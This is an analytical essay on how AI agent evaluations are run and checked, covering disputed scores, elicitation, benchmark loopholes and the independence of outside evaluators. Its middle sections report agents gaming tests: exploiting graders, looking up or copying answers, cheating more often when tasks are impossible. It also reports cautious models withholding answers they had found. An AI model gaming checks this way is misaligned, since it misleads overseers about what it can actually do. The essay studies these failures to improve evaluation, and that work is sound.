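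The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had that chance of acceptance, the probability of one or none getting in would be about 22%, so the result is compatible with both average and below-average work. The team had also picked the most promising ideas, experiments and drafts by hand. Yamada and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with many others at greater cost. This is true, but a user without the team's judgement would then have to find the good paper among the rest. The team itself judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

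The makers had by then rebuilt the automated reviewer on a newer model. Yamada and colleagues compare it with an experiment at another conference, in which two separate committees judged the same papers:

| Reviewer | Accepts a paper that should fail | Rejects a paper that should pass | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
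| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad papers, is almost the same for human reviewers and the automated reviewer, but they make opposite mistakes. A developer who kept every paper the automated reviewer accepted would keep about half of those that human reviewers had rejected.

With its usual instructions, the automated reviewer rated all three workshop papers below the conference standard. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, the automated reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. But a random pick from the three would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time. The makers report that the system's papers improve with newer models and more computation. That claim depends on the automated reviewer's scores, and three human-reviewed papers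 are too few to test it.

### When developers and outsiders report different scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems it was given. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3 differed in at least three ways. Epoch AI tested the released version, which was different from the one OpenAI tested in December. OpenAI obtained its higher score with a large computing budget. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI's internal harness may also have been stronger than Epoch AI's.

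The change in the problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one and the December model failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 15.5%.

To measure the other causes, someone would have to change one thing at a time. Let *S*(*v*, *b*, *h*, *q*) be the score of version *v* with budget *b* and harness *h* on problems *q*, with 1 for OpenAI's test and 2 for Epoch AI's. The gap is then the sum of four differences:

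- version: *S*(*v*₁, *b*₁, *h*₁, *q*₁) − *S*(*v*₂, *b*₁, *h*₁, *q*₁)
- budget: *S*(*v*₂, *b*₁, *h*₁, *q*₁) − *S*(*v*₂, *b*₂, *h*₁, *q*₁)
- harness: *S*(*v*₂, *b*₂, *h*₁, *q*₁) − *S*(*v*₂, *b*₂, *h*₂, *q*₁)
- problems: *S*(*v*₂, *b*₂, *h*₂, *q*₁) − *S*(*v*₂, *b*₂, *h*₂, *q*₂)

This takes five scores, and only the first and last have been published. The sizes of the four parts can also depend on the order of the changes, because a large budget may help more in a good harness than in a poor one. Both published scores may well have been accurate, but the released model would have solved fewer than a quarter of the problems under ordinary conditions.

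Outsiders who have the code can sometimes trace a gap between reported and reproduced scores to a particular setting. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the makers of a rival research system reran code from papers written by the second version of The AI Scientist and reproduced the claimed score in only 5 of 12 cases. In two of the seven failures, the code tuned itself only when the computer had a certain setting. That setting was different in the rerun, so the code used untuned values. Those two scores depended on an unreported condition but were not necessarily invented. The same audit reproduced all 12 of ScientistOne's own scores, but its makers designed the audit, so the comparison could be biased in its favor.

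### The objection that outsiders get too little out of a system

Developers' best reply to a low score from outside testers is that the testers did not know how to use the system. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to get a system's best performance. A developer knows which prompts and tools suit its model and has the budget for long runs, so a hurried outsider's score may be low because of the outsider's inexperience.

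This objection is partly valid for the test by Beel and colleagues. An undergraduate with basic knowledge of machine learning set up the system. Its makers had designed it around deep-learning experiments on graphics chips, but the test used a simple method on an ordinary processor. A more experienced user might have prevented some of the coding failures, but it is less clear that they could have prevented the invented numbers without checking every paper. A system that needs this much checking is less autonomous than its makers suggested.

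The objection is hard to disprove in general because a better prompt might always exist. It becomes testable if the developer writes down its settings and both sides run the same version of the model on the same new tasks:

| | Developer's settings | Outsider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | A | B |
| Outsider runs the test | C | D |

C − D is how much the outsider loses by using their own settings. If C matches A and D is much lower, the developer is right about elicitation. If C is well below A, the written settings don't account for the developer's score, and the cause may be luck, an unreported step or a different model. Comparing B with D shows whether the developer's staff score higher than outsiders with identical settings.

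The developer must choose its settings on the search set before anyone sees the new tasks. Otherwise, better elicitation would look the same as overfitting to the test. Both sides should report scores at several computing budgets. If the outsider's score is still rising at the largest budget, it probably understates what the system can do, while a flat score suggests more computation would add little. As with the comparison of harnesses, detecting a five-point difference would probably take about 400 tasks.

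The purpose of the test determines which settings matter most. A company buying an agent needs to know how the agent scores with settings the company can afford to run. Someone investigating whether an agent could do something dangerous needs to know the most a skilled user could get it to do.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests many agents with the same software. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. They cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks, so most published scores could not support a fair comparison. By October 2026, the data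 that Hardy and colleagues analysed had grown to 29,923 attempts with 54 models and 13 harnesses, although many combinations were still missing.

When everything was run in one place, giving a model more reasoning effort surprisingly lowered its accuracy in most comparisons. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while the small model o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

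Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, which inflated their scores. On another benchmark, agents were instructed not to guess, and cautious models such as Claude Opus 4.1 scored too low because they withheld answers even after finding the right information. In the airline tasks, some agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. A plain success rate can count that mistake the same as a harmless failure to book, although it is much worse for the customer.

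HAL also supports the developers' objection about elicitation. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness can fail without any visible error, making the agent appear less able than it is. When OpenAI removed one option from the interface to o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses stopped working until the HAL team repaired them. Some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, and some resellers could supply compressed versions by default. An outsider can therefore unknowingly test a different model from the one named in their report.

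### Searching for undeserved passes

In adversarial validation, an outsider may try to build something that scores well without the required ability.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploited weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks and solved no tasks. It scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of them, about 98% on the seventh and 73% on the eighth. This is strong evidence that a high score on those benchmarks did not, by itself, prove that an agent had completed the tasks.

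Ordinary agents sometimes find such weaknesses without being asked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its past evaluations and published the results in late 2025. On most of its benchmarks, agents rarely passed by gaming the test, but they tried to much more often. CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cases by hand and warn that their search tool may have missed others.

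The agents in those records are now old, and later ones may succeed more often. NIST, which houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more. NIST also says loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise a model that keeps to the task's purpose. A ranking can therefore be wrong even if only one of the agents uses the loophole.

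### From a possible exploit to an inflated score

The Berkeley result doesn't show that any published score came from an exploit. The researchers built their agent to attack the tests, whereas most developers ask their agents to solve the tasks. An agent may never notice a weakness, or may notice it and gain nothing. Suppose an agent passes a share *u* of all tasks through a shortcut, and would have passed a share *p* of those tasks without it. Its score is then too high by

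*u* × (1 − *p*)

If *u* is 2%, the inflation is at most two percentage points, even on a benchmark where a determined attacker could score 100%.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) sets three conditions for calling a score misleading. The test must make a shortcut available, the agent must use it, and the grader must give credit for the result. If an agent opens a file it should not have seen but does not use the contents, its score is still sound. A broken grader can also give credit to an agent that has no strategy at all, in which case the second condition does not apply.

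They then measure the inflation with a paired-score test, which compares the score through the shortcut with the score on the same task without it:

*G* = *S*exploit − *S*intended

The second score can come from rerunning the agent after closing the loophole, or from regrading the same work with a repaired grader. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues had both scores, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from a grader that had given full marks to an empty submission.

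The average of these gaps can't be used to correct other scores. Shao and colleagues built one of the five cases as a demonstration, and two came from problems that another benchmark's developers had found while building it. The smallest gap is from a benchmark called Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched a published solution averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. The agents' own behavior determined which group each run fell into, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rerunning the same agents without access to the solutions would be a better test.

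Shao and colleagues also audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, using a language model as the judge. The share of records with a misleading score was 67% on both Frontier Science and AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation tasks, but no more than 22% elsewhere. Five sets of records had no misleading scores. Some of the other percentages come from records that the researchers selected because they looked suspicious, so those percentages do not measure how common misleading scores are across the benchmarks concerned.

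The Frontier Science figures show why the paired score is necessary. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494, a success rate of 51%. The judge flagged 331 of the passes, mostly because the agent had found and copied a published solution. The true success rate could be anywhere from 17%, if the agents would have failed all 331 attempts without the shortcut, to 51%, if they would have passed them all anyway. Counting the flagged runs doesn't narrow this range. The judge also made mistakes. In a sample of 53 runs that people had checked, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two other runs.

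An outsider could apply the test to a published score by closing the known loopholes and rerunning the same agent on the same tasks, with the same budget and several attempts per task. The fixes must leave the agent's legitimate resources in place. Cutting off internet access, for example, prevents an agent from finding the answers but also from reading ordinary documentation, so the score could fall for both reasons. Blocking only the pages that contain answers is one way to separate the two effects. If the score barely changes, the exploits were possible but contributed little to the result. If it falls sharply, the size of the fall estimates how much of the published score came from the exploits.

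## Are outside evaluators independent enough?

An outsider who reruns an agent with the loopholes closed needs the agent, computing power and the freedom to publish the result. For the most advanced systems, the developer usually controls all three. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones worked with several developers. Some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

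### Money, staff, access, method and publication

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and each could bias a result differently.

| Independence of | An example of its loss | Possible effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer pays the evaluator, or a major donor owns shares in the developer | The evaluator avoids findings that could cost it funding |
| Staff | An evaluator used to work for the developer or hopes to | The developer gets the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases |
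| Access | The developer chooses the version, the time allowed and whom to invite back | The evaluator misses slow or rare failures, or softens criticism to be invited again |
| Method | The developer supplies the tasks, harness or scores | The outside result repeats the developer's overfitting or infrastructure bias |
| Publication | The developer can veto, edit or redact the report | Readers see fewer of the unfavourable findings |

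Poor access can lead outside evaluators to underestimate what an agent can do. The agent then looks worse on a coding benchmark, but safer on a test of whether it can break into a computer network. Developers therefore have more reason to help outside evaluators with the coding benchmark than with the break-in test.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it access and free tokens (units of model use). Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before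 METR approved it. If tuning had inflated some of the benchmark scores, METR's assessment would have reflected the error.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on the whole arrangement as well as the evaluator. It examines who designs the tests, who controls the computing power and model access, how long access lasts, and whether participants can publish and repeat the work. The public record of Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents did not include the duration of access or the terms for renewing it. A participant in that position might do honest work but be unable to check it later.

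Control over publication can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the public report, but METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in a share *p* of assessments, and companies withdraw from a share *w* of those but never from favourable ones. The share of published assessments that report a problem is then

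*p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *pw*)

If *p* is 40% and *w* is 50%, readers see problems in only 25% of the published assessments. These percentages illustrate the risk and are not estimates of what happened in METR's pilot.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt to set common terms is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

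Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the work. A checklist covers specifics, such as whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, and also requests versions without safety filters. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts payment for the cost of an assessment, but never payment that depends on the result.

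SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. A developer sees each report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal. The developer has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1 and deal directly with tuning to a known test, which declaring financial interests cannot prevent. It keeps one set of tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the others. It gives developers only overall results, so that they cannot optimise for individual tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations.

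In September 2026 the Forum published stricter terms for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes these conditions:

- Companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them.
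- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid private conversations with staff.
- Companies may redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.

The letter is a set of demands, so it does not by itself bind any company.

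### Bak-Coleman's objections

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the companies they evaluate. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published its staff's conflicts in full. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to a group that evaluates the oil industry but is backed by oil companies and a charity with oil money.

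*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against one evaluator. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it. These links are a reason to examine METR's judgements closely, but they do not show that they changed any finding.

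People involved in the Forum's work responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman then examined the standard for gaps. The standard's wording supports some of Bak-Coleman's objections better than others.

The objection about past and future employment is largely right. The checklist asks about people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, though the checklist answer was "No". But Bak-Coleman found out about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, and AEF-1's general rule on conflicts already covers job talks and recent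 employment. The checklist just doesn't prompt evaluators to mention them. A question about the past four years and any current job discussions would fix this.

The rule against control also has a gap, because it covers only the developer of the system under test. A rival company could control the evaluator without breaking it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a start-up that OpenAI chose as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that this does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of Goodfire's report on OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

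Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. None of the specific clauses Bak-Coleman quotes covers a donor's investments. The general rule might cover them if an evaluator considers them relevant, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. A better rule would require evaluators to ask their largest donors about their stakes in AI companies and publish the answers.

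Disclosure cannot remove an evaluator's dependence on the developer for future access. Suppose that after each assessment, there is a 90% chance that the developer invites the evaluator back. The evaluator can then expect nine more assessments. If a reputation for harshness lowers the chance to 80%, it can expect only four. METR writes in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships influenced the silent-exit option and how readily it contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question.

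METR has nevertheless criticised companies it depends on. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the reviewed part did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. One case cannot show how companies usually react, but it is evidence against the claim that an evaluator must approve of a company's work to be invited back.

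### Why access alone is not enough

By autumn 2026, evaluators were getting access they had lacked for years. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence include owning no shares in the company being evaluated.

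Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a partial answer. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say what kinds of evidence were missing and did so, but readers still have to trust its judgement about what the missing evidence means.

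That judgement is difficult even with full access. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's access let it reach this different view, but outsiders still did not have enough material to decide who was right.

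Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet ready for "auditing". An auditor needs precise claims and settled ways to check them, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Companies report scores on safety benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks, and an independent rerun would not reveal this. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, also describes open questions about the field's science and independence.

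Ordinary agent benchmarks are easier to audit than assessments of catastrophic risk, because a coding patch either passes a well-made test or fails it. Evaluators with access to the agent and its logs can therefore settle much more about a benchmark result than about catastrophic risk.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

An independent finding has little practical effect if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Casper and three co-authors looked for public signs that companies had responded to such findings. They identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026.

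They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about a named model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own safety policies. Of those, 179 met a stricter test of significance that the researchers had defined in advance. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding.

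For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no such response. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 were taken up in public policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

This is good evidence that companies rarely show the public how they respond to outside findings, but weaker evidence that they do nothing, because a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not responding. A company may also have found the fault itself and had no reason to credit outsiders. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be well below 86%. To measure it, someone would have to retest the faults. The Belfer researchers recommend formal follow-up and verification of this kind.

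### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

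The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. An employee can be authorised to speak to an evaluator and still share something improperly. But whichever side is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious, especially if they don't know what they may tell an evaluator. The Forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators. An agreement for embedded evaluation could list what employees may share, name someone who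 can quickly approve anything else, and protect employees who follow those rules.

### What the law requires and proposes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets them do this themselves. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They may skip the independent testing if the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. Signing the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. The code requires adequate access for outside evaluators but does not specify exactly how much.

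The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compared three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
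| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |

Government evaluators with a legal right of entry would not depend on companies to invite them back, but they could still lack expertise and would depend on politicians for their budget. American companies have made voluntary promises, which they can abandon much more easily than legal duties. Anthropic reports that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

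### In-house evaluation and outside checks

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know how they trained a model and which earlier versions failed, and they can test a new version the same day without negotiating a contract. They can also study material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to release. In-house teams sometimes publish awkward results, as OpenAI did when it found that many tasks in benchmarks it had recommended were broken.

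The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes a system in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders confirming or supplementing their work where appropriate. This system is weak because the company decides when outside work is appropriate. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria for identifying who is capable of developing an evaluation, and then who is suitable. The candidates are governments, governments working with contractors, outside organisations funded by grants, and the companies themselves. A company may be the only candidate that knows enough to build a test but still be a poor choice to judge its own result.

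Outside review of an internal report is the least demanding arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. Reviewers working this way can find a bad argument but will usually miss a wrong number, because they do not see the underlying data.

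Embedded evaluators can check the data, but they have closer ties to the people they are checking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreements that settle access, information security, conflicts of interest and legal protection in advance. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not become too familiar with one company, though each new team then has to learn the company's systems.

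Splitting the work on an agent benchmark could preserve most of the benefit of the developer's knowledge without giving the developer control of the result. The developer would choose the harness and settings and fix them before the test. Outsiders would write the tasks, run the grader and publish the score. SecureBio's private tasks and the double-blind pilot both use parts of this arrangement.

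Outside evaluators also need funding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies contribute to a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But if the companies' own association chose who received grants, evaluators would still have to please the industry as a whole. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, distributing it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems. A body outside the industry should handle at least the last two.

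### Testing whether independence changes findings

Medicine has better evidence on this question than AI does. A Cochrane review cited by Bak-Coleman found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. Researchers could start a similar comparison with the Belfer Center's 449 reports by recording each evaluator's funding and staff ties and how often it reported adverse findings. A difference would be hard to interpret, though, because evaluators with close ties often get better access and so may find more problems even if they judge each one more leniently.

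An experiment could separate the two effects. The organisers would prepare files of evidence from real evaluations, remove the conclusions and give the same files to reviewers with and without ties to the developer. Each reviewer would decide whether the evidence supported the developer's claim. If reviewers with ties accepted 60% of claims and those without accepted 40%, the organisers would need about 95 separate judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some files should name the developer and others should hide it, because loyalty can only affect reviewers who know whose claim they are judging.

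To measure the effect of control over publication, evaluators could register every assessment when it starts and leave a sealed copy of their first draft with a third party. Researchers could later count the assessments that were never published and compare the drafts with the published reports. If both groups of reviewers reached the same conclusions from the same files, but unfavourable findings often disappeared between draft and publication, evaluators would need a stronger right to publish, and stricter rules about staff and donors would do little good.
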